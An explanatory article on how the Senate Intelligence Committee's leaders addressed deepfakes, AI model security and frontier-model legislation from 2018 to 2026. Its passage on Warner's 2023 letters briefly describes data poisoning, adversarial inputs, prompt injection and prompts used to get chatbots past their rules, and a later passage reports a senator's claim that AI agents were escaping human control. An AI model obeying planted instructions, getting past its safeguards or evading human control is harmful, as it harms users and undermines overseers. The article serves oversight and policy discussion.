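# The leaders of the US Senate Intelligence Committee on AI threats, deepfakes and China

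## Who leads the Senate Intelligence Committee, and why did it take up deepfakes?

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the country's spy agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The Senate created it in 1976, after a panel of senators investigated those agencies. Its members review the intelligence budget, question officials (often behind closed doors) and draft the intelligence authorization act, the yearly law that authorizes and directs the agencies.

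Four senators have led the committee since 2017: the Republicans Richard Burr, Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, and the Democrat Mark Warner. Their work on artificial intelligence began with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that falsely show a person saying or doing something. They later turned to the security of AI models and China's access to AI chips.

The committee's official description, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, covers "the intelligence activities and programs of the United States Government". The committee studies those activities, proposes laws about them and checks that they stay within bounds. That description doesn't cover a company that sells a chatbot or a social network that hosts a faked video. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles most bills on the technology industry, and the Banking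 Committee handles export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The Intelligence Committee can take up AI when a foreign government uses it against the United States or when US spy agencies use it.

### What the chair and vice chair can do

Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the majority leader selects the committee's chair at the start of each two-year Congress, and the minority leader selects a vice chair, who fills in when the chair is absent. On most Senate committees, the senior minority member has no right to fill in for the chair.

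The *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* let the chair preside and call meetings beyond the regular Tuesday ones, which in practice gives the chair control of the agenda. But five members can force a meeting if the chair has ignored their request for a week. The chair and vice chair approve staff jointly, unless a majority of the committee votes to confirm an appointment, and both must agree before anyone passes secret material to most outsiders. An investigation can start only if five members ask the chair or vice chair to authorize it, and the minority has enough members to make that request alone.

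Either leader may issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but only after the committee authorizes it by majority vote. In late 2026 the committee had nine Republicans and eight members on the Democratic side, so Warner, as vice chair, could not force a technology company to produce documents if every Republican voted no. Asking the full Senate to enforce a subpoena takes another majority vote.

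Most of what these senators have done on AI used none of those powers. Any senator can write a letter to a company, and the company can ignore it. The letter's force comes from publicity and the recipient's knowledge that the sender may one day help write a law. The committee can hold a hearing and subpoena witnesses, who may testify under oath, but a hearing produces a public record and no order to anyone. A senator's own bill can apply to private companies, but it goes to whichever committee has jurisdiction, often not this one, and has no legal effect unless it passes both houses and becomes law. The intelligence authorization act is the only one of these instruments that the committee itself drafts and that regularly becomes law. It can order an agency to write a report, change a practice or stop one. It is mainly directed at government agencies, though, so the committee has least power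 over the companies to which its leaders have addressed many of their requests.

### The leaders since 2017

| From | Chair | Vice chair |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Richard Burr (Republican, North Carolina) | Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) |
| May 2020 | Marco Rubio (Republican, Florida), acting | Mark Warner |
| Early 2021 | Mark Warner | Marco Rubio |
| January 2025 | Tom Cotton (Republican, Arkansas) | Mark Warner |

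Burr had already chaired the committee for two years when Warner became vice chair. Burr stepped aside in May 2020 while federal investigators examined his stock sales from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Justice Department closed the case without charges. Rubio left the Senate in January 2025 to become secretary of state. Warner has held one of the two top posts without a break, which partly explains why his name is on so much of the committee leaders' work on AI.

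Warner will probably become chair again in January 2027. Democrats took nine Republican Senate seats on November 3, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Warner won his own race by nearly 23 points, according to Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026). He says his fourth term will be his last, the radio reporter Michael Pope reported in *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term* (2026). Two weeks later, Pope's *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026) put Warner in line for the chair.

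The choice belongs to the incoming majority leader, Chuck Schumer. On November 10, Warner declined to commit to backing Schumer for that job, but this does not seem to have hurt him much. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), published on December 3, gives the Democrats 56 seats and names Warner vice chair of the Democratic Conference. That is a party post, unrelated to the vice chair of the committee, and the announcement does not cover committee chairs. Cotton won re-election the same night as Warner, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Tom Cotton wins reelection to U.S. Senate from Arkansas* (2026). The Republican leader will decide whether Cotton stays on as vice chair of the committee.

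### From the Russia inquiry to faked video

The committee's interest in deepfakes grew out of its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which it opened in 2017 and which Burr and Warner ran together across party lines. The second volume of the inquiry's report, *Russia's Use of Social Media*, came out in October 2019 and dealt mainly with the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online. The committee found that the company had worked at the Kremlin's direction to damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump, had targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and had become more active after election day. The senators recommended that platforms share more information about foreign campaigns with the government and each other, that Congress consider making public who buys online political advertisements, and that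 the executive branch warn the public and set up an interagency task force.

Those operators had mostly invented identities, such as an activist in Texas or a Black rights group, and posted fairly ordinary text and pictures under those names. Deepfake tools offered them a new ability to fake evidence of what a real politician had said or done.

Rubio made that argument before the volume appeared, in a speech on July 19, 2018 at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. He was then an ordinary member of the committee. *‘Deep Fake’ Technology Is a Threat to National Security* (del Guidice, 2018) reports that he began by saying that threatening the United States had once taken aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but now took an internet connection and, increasingly, the ability to make a realistic fake video. Hobbyists that year were already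 swapping faces with FakeApp, a free program.

He then described an attack in which someone releases a fake video a night or two before an election, most people who see it on television believe it, and there is no time to correct it. Rubio thought viewers would be fooled because political coverage, driven by conflict, has taught them to expect the worst. He said the capability and the willingness both existed: "All that is missing is the execution, and we are not ready for it." He named Russia as the most likely culprit.

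Rubio also argued in the speech that Russia's main goal in 2016 was to leave the next president, whoever it was, under suspicion for years. A deepfake could serve that goal without deciding an election, and even if it were exposed within a week, because people would keep arguing about it. Fifteen months later, his own committee reported in its volume on social media that Russia had clearly preferred Trump, which fits poorly with Rubio's account. Deepfakes are a concern either way, because a forged video could help a campaign for one candidate as well as a campaign to spread distrust.

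Rubio admitted that he had few remedies to offer. He wanted producers, editors and political figures to know that such fakes were possible, and he wanted a debate on how to protect the country without giving up privacy and free speech.

### The letters and the law of 2019

Warner and Rubio made a more concrete request on October 2, 2019, days before the volume on social media came out. They wrote to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit, LinkedIn, Tumblr, Snapchat, Imgur, TikTok, Pinterest and Twitch. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), they wanted shared industry standards for removing, archiving and otherwise handling synthetic media as soon as possible, with the 2020 election in mind. They complained of "limited progress" after numerous meetings and public hearings.

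The senators put seven questions to each company. They asked whether users could post intentionally misleading media and whether the company could detect it. They also asked how the company would judge a complaint that a recording is fake, how it would tell users that it had removed or replaced a file, and whether it would keep an archive of fakes and open it to outside researchers. Recommendation algorithms can promote a deepfake further because it draws views, so the senators asked how each company would limit the spread of such posts. The last question covered wholly invented articles presented as news.

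No company had a legal duty to answer the letters. Some platforms changed their rules soon afterwards. Facebook announced a ban on certain misleading deepfakes in January 2020, and Twitter began to label manipulated media that March. But an election was coming and the press was asking the same questions, so the timing is only weak evidence that the letters caused either change.

Congress passed the law in December 2019 in an intelligence authorization act, which was part of that year's defense policy act. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called it the first federal statute on deepfakes. As he quoted it, the act required the government to assess how foreign governments, their intelligence services, affiliated bodies and individuals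 "could use or are using machine-manipulated media" to harm national security. The assessment had to include past, present and possible future efforts by China and Russia. Congress also authorized a competition with up to $5 million in prizes for technology that detects deepfakes automatically.

Neither provision required anything of Facebook or YouTube. The intelligence agencies, which the committee does oversee, had to write the report, and the prize was meant to encourage researchers. The act's passage doesn't show whether the agencies followed through. The report was due to congressional committees, which can keep such reports secret, and the act authorized the contest without guaranteeing that it would be held.

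### Rubio's second warning, and the fake Rubio

By 2023 ChatGPT had made generative AI familiar, and Rubio, now vice chair, returned to the subject in an opinion article for the *Washington Examiner*. Fox Business' *Rubio issues stark AI warning regarding national security* quotes his examples of fake footage of the White House announcing a military draft and false images of Trump's arrest. He had earlier named Russia as a likely user, and now added the Chinese Communist Party, Iran, cybercriminals and terrorists.

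Rubio's view of who could be trusted to respond had changed more. In 2019 he had asked platforms to label and remove fakes. In 2023 he wrote that the Biden administration's plan for a system to identify AI fakes was "not enough", partly because government understood the technology poorly and partly because Democrats were using the labels of misinformation and disinformation to "censor and suppress viewpoints". The partisan charge reflects a real difficulty, since somebody has to decide what counts as a fake, and the decision will do little good if half the country distrusts whoever makes it. But his position left him with no institution he was willing to trust with a threat he called urgent. Molina (2023) reported in *Rubio Warns That 'Deepfake is Dangerous'* that he released an advertisement that November, which reused footage of the Heritage speech and advised people to learn to tell fact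 from fiction.

In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor, according to press reports that Krishnamoorthi cited in his letter that July. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that month that the impostor was probably trying to extract information or gain access to accounts. Six years after Congress had ordered a study of the danger, Krishnamoorthi asked the State Department whether it had any procedure for checking that a message from a senior foreign official was genuine.

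Rubio correctly predicted that the tools would become cheap and convincing, and that people would use them against political leaders. But the attack he described in 2018 was a public video, shown on television just before a vote, with a hostile state behind it. The fake Rubio contacted a handful of officials privately, and Krishnamoorthi had no information tying it to a foreign government. An earlier case came somewhat closer to Rubio's scenario. In 2024, a deepfake caller posing as a senior Ukrainian official tried to get sensitive information about that year's election from Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. But that caller was also trying to deceive an official rather than voters.

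The warning in the 2019 letters has held up better. Warner and Rubio wrote that the gravest harm from deepfakes was to "the public's trust in the information it consumes", more than to the person depicted. Senator James Risch, a member of the Intelligence Committee who also chaired Foreign Relations in 2025, told NOTUS that when he talked to Rubio he always asked, "Is this really you, Marco?" Risch had recently received a call from someone who claimed the speaker of the House wanted to talk to him. He was suspicious and called the Senate majority leader to find out whether there was a real emergency.

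## What did the leaders ask of technology companies, and what did they get?

Mark Warner wrote to AI developers and social networks in four rounds between 2023 and 2026, asking first about the security of their models and later about elections. He wrote as an individual senator, so the companies did not have to answer, though most did in 2024. Platforms had also been free to ignore him in 2019, when he and Marco Rubio wrote to them about deepfakes.

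### The 2023 letters on model security

Senator Mark Warner sent the first letters on April 26, 2023, to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Scale AI and Percipient.ai. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) reproduces the text. Warner asked each company sixteen questions, with answers due in a month, and named weaknesses that he considered distinct from those of ordinary software. A developer may not know where its training data came from or whether it is accurate. An attacker can tamper with that data so that the finished model misbehaves (data poisoning), or craft an input that makes a sound model go wrong (an adversarial example). One question was about prompt injection, in which a model carries out instructions that an attacker has planted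 in text it reads.

Warner also worried that people could misuse a working model. Over the previous six months, researchers had used clever prompts to get around the rules of public chatbots and obtain malware, phishing messages and disinformation. He asked the companies how they watched for forbidden uses, whether anyone tested their systems and how they had handled past security incidents.

On July 21 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety and security commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In letters that August, Warner (2023) told companies they had now promised much of what he requested in April. But the promises applied largely to their most advanced models. Warner argued that weaker models can be the most frequently misused, partly because more people use them. He added that the companies seemed unwilling to extend the commitments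 to those models or to the ones they had released for anyone to download.

An incident the following January supports him. Before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant sent voters robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The consultant used voice-cloning software, which doesn't require a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time).

*Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) describes two other complaints Warner made to Biden. He said the companies had promised little that protected ordinary people directly, so he wanted commitments against nonconsensual sexual images, social scoring, real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. He also said leading companies had privately admitted they wouldn't know how best to tell the government about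 a suspected break-in or a foreign group using their tools to mislead voters. The committee had just approved a provision on this reporting problem in its annual intelligence bill.

Senator Mark Warner also sent the August letters to six companies that had not joined the White House commitments: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked each company how it planned to make its products more secure, according to his office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023).

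### The 2024 Tech Accord

Technology companies announced the next voluntary pledge, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. It gave Warner something more specific to ask about. The accord covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

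The signatories made eight commitments that ran through 2024. They agreed to develop technology to identify AI-made media or certify real media, assess their models for election risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and deal appropriately with what they found. They also agreed to share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, keep consulting outside experts, and support public education.

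Most of this is loosely worded. Companies were "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels, and several commitments give examples of what a company might do but require none of them. The accord excludes research models and products meant mainly for other businesses. It contains no reporting schedule, audits or penalties. It also acknowledges that no combination of watermarks, labels and detection tools can remove the risk entirely.

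Warner and Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, welcomed it the same day. Warner and Graham (2024), in *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham*, called it a constructive step, promised to hold the industry accountable and said it was too early to know how well it would work.

### Nine questions and twenty replies

Three months later, on May 14, Warner asked the signatories what they had done. He gave them ten days to answer nine questions, which are printed in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked about content credentials, the data attached to a media file that records where it came from and how it was edited. He also asked what the companies had done for voters, journalists, candidates and election officials, and how many people their education campaigns had reached.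 Other questions covered how a victim of impersonation could complain and whether platforms would join a shared database of offending material.

Some of Warner's questions went further than the accord. He asked, for example, whether companies required customers who built an AI model into their own products to keep the content credentials, although the accord excluded most business-to-business uses.

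The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), dated August 7, lists 20 companies that replied. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not. Together these make 24 companies, which matches the total in Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024). Warner had listed 26 recipients in May because he counted LinkedIn and GitHub separately from Microsoft, which owns them. An early count of 19 replies probably left out the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, whose letter is dated August 8.

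The replies differed a good deal in what they offered.

OpenAI's answer (Makanju, 2024) was mostly about marking and recognizing images. The company had begun attaching credentials to pictures from its image generator, DALL·E 3, using the standard of an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It planned to do the same for video. It was also testing a classifier, a program that estimates the likelihood that DALL·E 3 made a given image. Makanju reported "high accuracy" without giving a figure, and admitted that the classifier was less reliable at telling DALL·E 3's images from those of other AI models. ChatGPT directed Americans who asked where to vote to a site run by state election officials. The letter offered little to people who had been impersonated, since the only reporting mechanism it described was in OpenAI's store for customized chatbots.

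Google answered the questions in order. Isakowitz (2024) wrote that the company put invisible watermarks in images, text and video from its AI products. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic synthetic material, and showed a more prominent label on videos about sensitive subjects such as elections. Google was more specific than OpenAI about money and reach, citing €25 million for a European media literacy fund and more than four billion showings of YouTube's election panels in 2020, though the figure for the panels predates the tools Warner was asking about. Google began its answer about how it had worked with candidates on the misuse of its AI by discussing account security.

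X, formerly Twitter, relied on its users, and much of its letter (Fernández, 2024) describes Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. X copies notes on images and videos to other posts with the same media, so about 3,500 of these notes were showing on more than 331,000 posts. In the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, the median note took five hours to appear, which is fast for a fact check but might be too slow for a fake released on the eve of an election. X was still working on a way for users to label their posts as AI-generated, and was "exploring" ways to detect such material itself. The letter didn't mention content credentials or answer the question about a common database.

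Warner thanked the companies and said they had clear policies, but he criticized a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcement. The letters from OpenAI and X support this, since neither gave a budget or staff numbers. He was disappointed that few companies offered victims of impersonation a clear way to complain. He also found little sustained work with local media and election officials, which seems a little harsh on X, whose letter described exercises with local officials in several states.

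His greatest concern was that the companies had no robust, standard way to share information about fakes, and their replies support him. OpenAI's classifier was built for DALL·E 3. Amazon and ElevenLabs also had detection tools, but according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, Amazon's worked only on images from its own generator and ElevenLabs' was for its own audio. A social network checking an upload would have needed a separate tool from each developer, and might still have missed a fake made with software from a company that had not signed any agreement.

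### The September 2024 hearing

On September 18, 2024, seven weeks before the election, the committee held an open hearing on foreign threats and the role of American technology companies. Kent Walker of Google's parent Alphabet, Nick Clegg of Meta and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified. Elon Musk's X declined to send anyone (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

Smith told the senators that the most dangerous moment would be the last 48 hours before the vote. He cited Slovakia, where a faked recording of a party leader had circulated just before the 2023 election. The Slovak fake was audio, but the attack was otherwise close to the one Rubio had described in 2018. Microsoft's *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024) summarizes Smith's written testimony, in which he committed the company to the principles of free expression and voter protection.

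Limiting foreign influence can conflict with protecting Americans' speech. Warner tried to avoid this problem by concentrating on foreign governments, according to a report carried by TechYes. He stressed that domestic speech was not his main concern and that both Republican and Democratic states had passed laws on election deepfakes. Rubio answered that the matter was "complicated", because foreign agents often amplify opinions that Americans already hold. If a Russian account repeats an American's view of the war in Ukraine, a platform that suppresses the view also silences the American.

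Republicans could cite a recent example of official pressure. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the House Judiciary Committee that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes. Warner could not punish a platform for its answers, but he had introduced bills to regulate these companies.

The objection is weaker when the content is a forged recording rather than an opinion, because no political viewpoint depends on a candidate having said something he didn't say. It still applies to satire and to clips that may or may not be fake. Two of the replies to Warner described arrangements that a critic of official pressure might dislike. Google let government agencies and other approved organizations flag content for faster review, though it said it judged those posts by the same rules as any others. X promised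 state election officials a direct route for reporting violations. Officials could use these channels to get a false polling date removed quickly, but also to complain about a critic.

### Which pledges did the companies keep?

The fullest attempt to find out is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center looked at what each of 27 signatories had reported on three occasions: in reply to Warner, in an update for the accord's website in September 2024, and in answer to its own request that December. Warner did best. About 85 percent of companies gave him some information, while fewer than half responded to either of the other requests. (One signatory, Zefr, had no chance to answer him, because his office never wrote to it.)

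The center rated each report against each of the eight commitments. "Met" required specific actions across the whole commitment, and "partially met" meant that the company had offered some evidence but too little detail. Each company's final score took its best rating from the three occasions. The scores for four of the companies show how uneven the results were:

| Commitment | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic | Arm |
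|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to mark or verify media | Met | Met | Partially met | Met |
| Assess models for election risk | Not met | Met | Met | n/a |
| Detect deceptive content | Partially met | Met | Met | n/a |
| Act on deceptive content | Partially met | Met | Met | n/a |
| Share methods across the industry | Met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Transparency to the public | Partially met | Not met | Met | n/a |
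| Work with outside experts | Met | Met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Public education | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

These grades measure what the companies reported more than what they did. The Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025) explains that the evaluators accepted the companies' statements without checking them independently. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5 percent went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose report did not mention the commitment. Anthropic was rated "not met" on public education because it said nothing about the subject. Google's work on media literacy was rated "partially met" based on a vague sentence on the accord's website and "met" based on the detailed account it had sent Warner.

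A low rating can also reflect a disagreement about method. Adobe lost marks on detection partly because it had told Warner that detection tools weren't yet accurate enough to rely on and that it preferred to record where a file came from. That position is defensible, and a company that deployed a poor detector might have scored better.

Warner's questions probably drew out detail that companies wouldn't otherwise have published, but the replies covered only 75 percent of the commitments on average. The center praised the companies that gave full answers, but concluded that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules. It recommended that signatories of any future accord pay for independent audits.

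### How much did deepfakes matter in 2024?

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) agreed that AI had not had the catastrophic effect on the US election that some had predicted, but warned that researchers lacked the data for firm conclusions. The New Hampshire robocalls did happen, as did a Russian effort to smear Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, with manipulated media. Warner later wrote that these had "largely failed" to affect the elections in a meaningful way.

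It is harder to say whether the accord deserves any credit. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) gives some to AI companies and public policy. But the outcome would have been the same if few people had tried hard to use deepfakes or if voters had mostly ignored them, and the companies' reports of their own compliance can't show which explanation is right. The Brennan Center worried that fakes and chatbot errors were already gradually degrading the information voters rely on, whether or not they changed a result.

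### The letters of March 2026

The accord's commitments had expired by the next national election. On March 16, 2026, Warner, now vice chair, wrote to 17 companies: Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, OpenAI, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, Synthesia, TikTok US and xAI. Nearly half of them had not signed the accord under those names. The recipients all made or distributed media or the models that generate it, and no longer included the chip designer Arm or the security firms on the 2024 list.

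After asking companies in 2024 what they were doing, Warner now recommended steps for them to take. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) lists six recommendations for makers of AI and editing tools and ten for platforms. He set no deadline and invited public commitments instead of answers. Several recommendations addressed gaps he had found in 2024. He wanted developers to share their detection methods with platforms and trustworthy news organizations, and to set up rapid-response channels for journalists to check suspicious files. He also wanted them to put visible watermarks on what their tools produce and require business customers to keep the credentials. He asked platforms to screen uploads for those signals and keep a public database of election fakes that broke their rules. Both groups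 were to look for impersonation campaigns themselves and contact the victims, rather than wait for complaints.

Warner gave two reasons for urgency, the rapid improvement of the tools and an "abrupt pullback in federal resources". As a third reason, his office cited AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, had released the previous week. Warner had tried to limit the 2024 hearing to foreign interference, but these videos came from one of the two main US parties.

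By June a few companies had published plans for the midterms, which *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares. OpenAI came closest to what Warner wanted on media. It was adding both C2PA credentials and Google's watermark to what its tools generated, had opened a tool that lets anyone check an image for them, and offered to help social networks use these signals. OpenAI acknowledged in its guidance that a determined person could remove them. Google had let politicians use YouTube's tool for finding copies of a person's likeness, which partly meets Warner's request that platforms look for impersonation themselves. Anthropic's models don't generate images, audio or video, so much of the letter hardly applied to it. Its plan covered political bias, accurate voting information and tests of whether its models would help run a deceptive campaign.

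The other companies had done less by that point. Meta had described how it labeled AI-made advertisements and used C2PA data to identify AI-generated posts, but had not described the safeguards on its own AI models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. Bernard noted that in 2024 several companies had published their main statements later in the year. Companies deciding how much of Warner's list to adopt also had to consider the political risks. Bernard pointed out that conservatives were accusing AI companies of bias, and that Donald Trump had later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over his politically neutral donation to election offices in 2020.

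## Which AI rules have they proposed, and which became law?

Mark Warner's early AI bills dealt with standards and reporting. By 2026 he wanted companies to give the government their most capable models before release, but neither of his two bills on this has passed. The AI rules that the committee's leaders got into law came through the yearly intelligence authorization acts and mostly bind the spy agencies.

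### The bills of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Warner and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced a bill that would have required federal agencies to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework when using AI. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The framework would have stayed voluntary for private companies.

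Warner introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024 with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The bill would have created a database of all breaches of AI systems, according to The Verge's *AI security bill aims to prevent safety breaches of AI models*. It also proposed a center at the National Security Agency (NSA) where researchers could study commercial models with the owners' consent. Congress set up an AI Security Center at the NSA that December, through the authorization act, but left out the research facility.

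Warner dropped the condition of consent in July 2026. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* quotes his prepared remarks, in which he argued that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognize a threat but don't act until after a crisis. He said of AI, "We're not putting this genie back in the bottle," and rejected calls from the left for a moratorium on building data centers, a major issue in Virginia, where he was running for re-election.

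### The Secure AI Development Act

Warner introduced the bill, S. 5061, on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model as any model, or system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

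Some other proposals for regulating AI decide which models to cover by the amount of computing used to train them. That is easier to apply, because a developer knows the figure before testing the model, but it can miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous. Warner's definition would cover such a model, but it is rather open-ended, since people can modify many ordinary models to do things their developers never intended.

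An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would decide which capabilities count. Five officials, including the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts. Some of the experts would come from AI companies, so the board would need rules to keep members from voting on matters that directly benefit their employers. The board would have to hold its first meeting within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for its evaluations. The duty to hand over models could take effect before the evaluations are ready, so developers might at first have to decide for themselves whether they were covered.

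A company with a frontier model would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to it at least 21 calendar days before release. The company would have to supply the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then run the model itself, which allows much deeper testing than sending it questions over the internet. Operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could also use the NSA's test facility to find out how a new model might affect their systems.

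The NSA would share security guidance based on the tests, but the company wouldn't have to follow it. The company could release the model even if the NSA found that it could break into the software of an electricity grid, because the bill gives no agency the power to block a release.

Developers would also have to enter each frontier model in a public registry at NIST before release, though they could contest the need to register. Companies that fail to give the NSA access on time would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance, so a company that kept its model available for 30 days without giving access would owe at least $3 million. The bill sets no maximum fine, but the minimum would be a small expense for the largest AI companies. The penalty clause doesn't cover a failure to register.

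A company could also avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access during the seven days' notice that the attorney general would have to give before taking action. This works for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but a company that has published the weights can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the bill leaves out

Lawyers at King & Spalding called the bill "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) identifies several gaps. The bill doesn't say what happens if the NSA can't finish its tests in 21 days, and it doesn't make release conditional on finishing them. It also has no process for settling disagreements over the results and doesn't explain how a company would take part in a review that involves classified information.

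The NSA's lack of a deadline could also affect the fines. Read literally, the penalty clause would let fines against a company that handed over its model late keep growing until the NSA issued its guidance, a date the company would not control. Congress could fix this fairly easily by giving the agency a deadline, but the lawyers thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

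Much of the rest of S. 5061 is closer to Warner's earlier, voluntary approach. NIST would create a confidential way for companies, researchers and others to report AI incidents, and would publish a database that omits the names of those affected unless they consent. This would address the reporting problem companies described to Warner in 2023. The bill would also start a pilot program of at least three years in which the NSA shares intelligence on foreign theft and sabotage with AI companies that serve the government.

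Other provisions deal with the flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. NIST would have to plan for many more of them, including how to decide which to fix first. The government sometimes keeps a flaw secret so that its own hackers can use it, and officials from several agencies weigh that advantage against the benefit of telling the manufacturer. The director of national intelligence would have to report on whether that balance changes now that attackers can use AI to find the same flaws faster.

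### The rest of the July package

Two of Warner's measures concerned deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would let victims sue over AI-generated child sexual abuse material that uses their likeness, and would bar federal agencies from buying systems that can produce such material or nonconsensual intimate images. A separate 2026 discussion draft on frontier models is also called the SAFE AI Act. Warner also planned to reintroduce a bill directing financial regulators to address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets.

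*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes several proposals that have little to do with intelligence. The AI AGENT Act would let trusted AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, use major online platforms if they serve that person's interests and protect their data. Another bill would make large data centers publish their energy and water use. It would also limit a tax break for those that don't meet environmental standards and use the revenue to retrain workers. Warner had already worked with Republicans on AI and the economy. He and Mike Rounds proposed a commission on long-term strategy, and he and Josh Hawley proposed better measurement of AI's effect on jobs. He had no cosponsors when he introduced S. 5061.

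### Cruz's objection

Warner tried again on September 24 with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). Under S. 5061, the government and its partners would do the testing, and developers would have to provide the model. The new bill would also give the government early access. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes a safety board under the Commerce Department and a requirement to share new models with the federal government before their public release.

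Schatz told Grube that AI agents were already escaping human control and doing real harm, and that the companies building them shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Warner thought the public mood had changed over the previous two weeks. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters.

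Warner made the request on September 29, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Two days later, Warner said he would continue, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. A new bill on such a contested subject had almost no chance of passing this way, but the attempt put a Republican on record as having stopped it, five weeks before an election.

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was open to some federal rules on AI. Earlier that month, he had said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, on "legislation to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the talks considered it the only viable AI safety bill before 2027. That gave Cruz an obvious reason to block a competing bill that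 two Democrats had written and no committee had examined.

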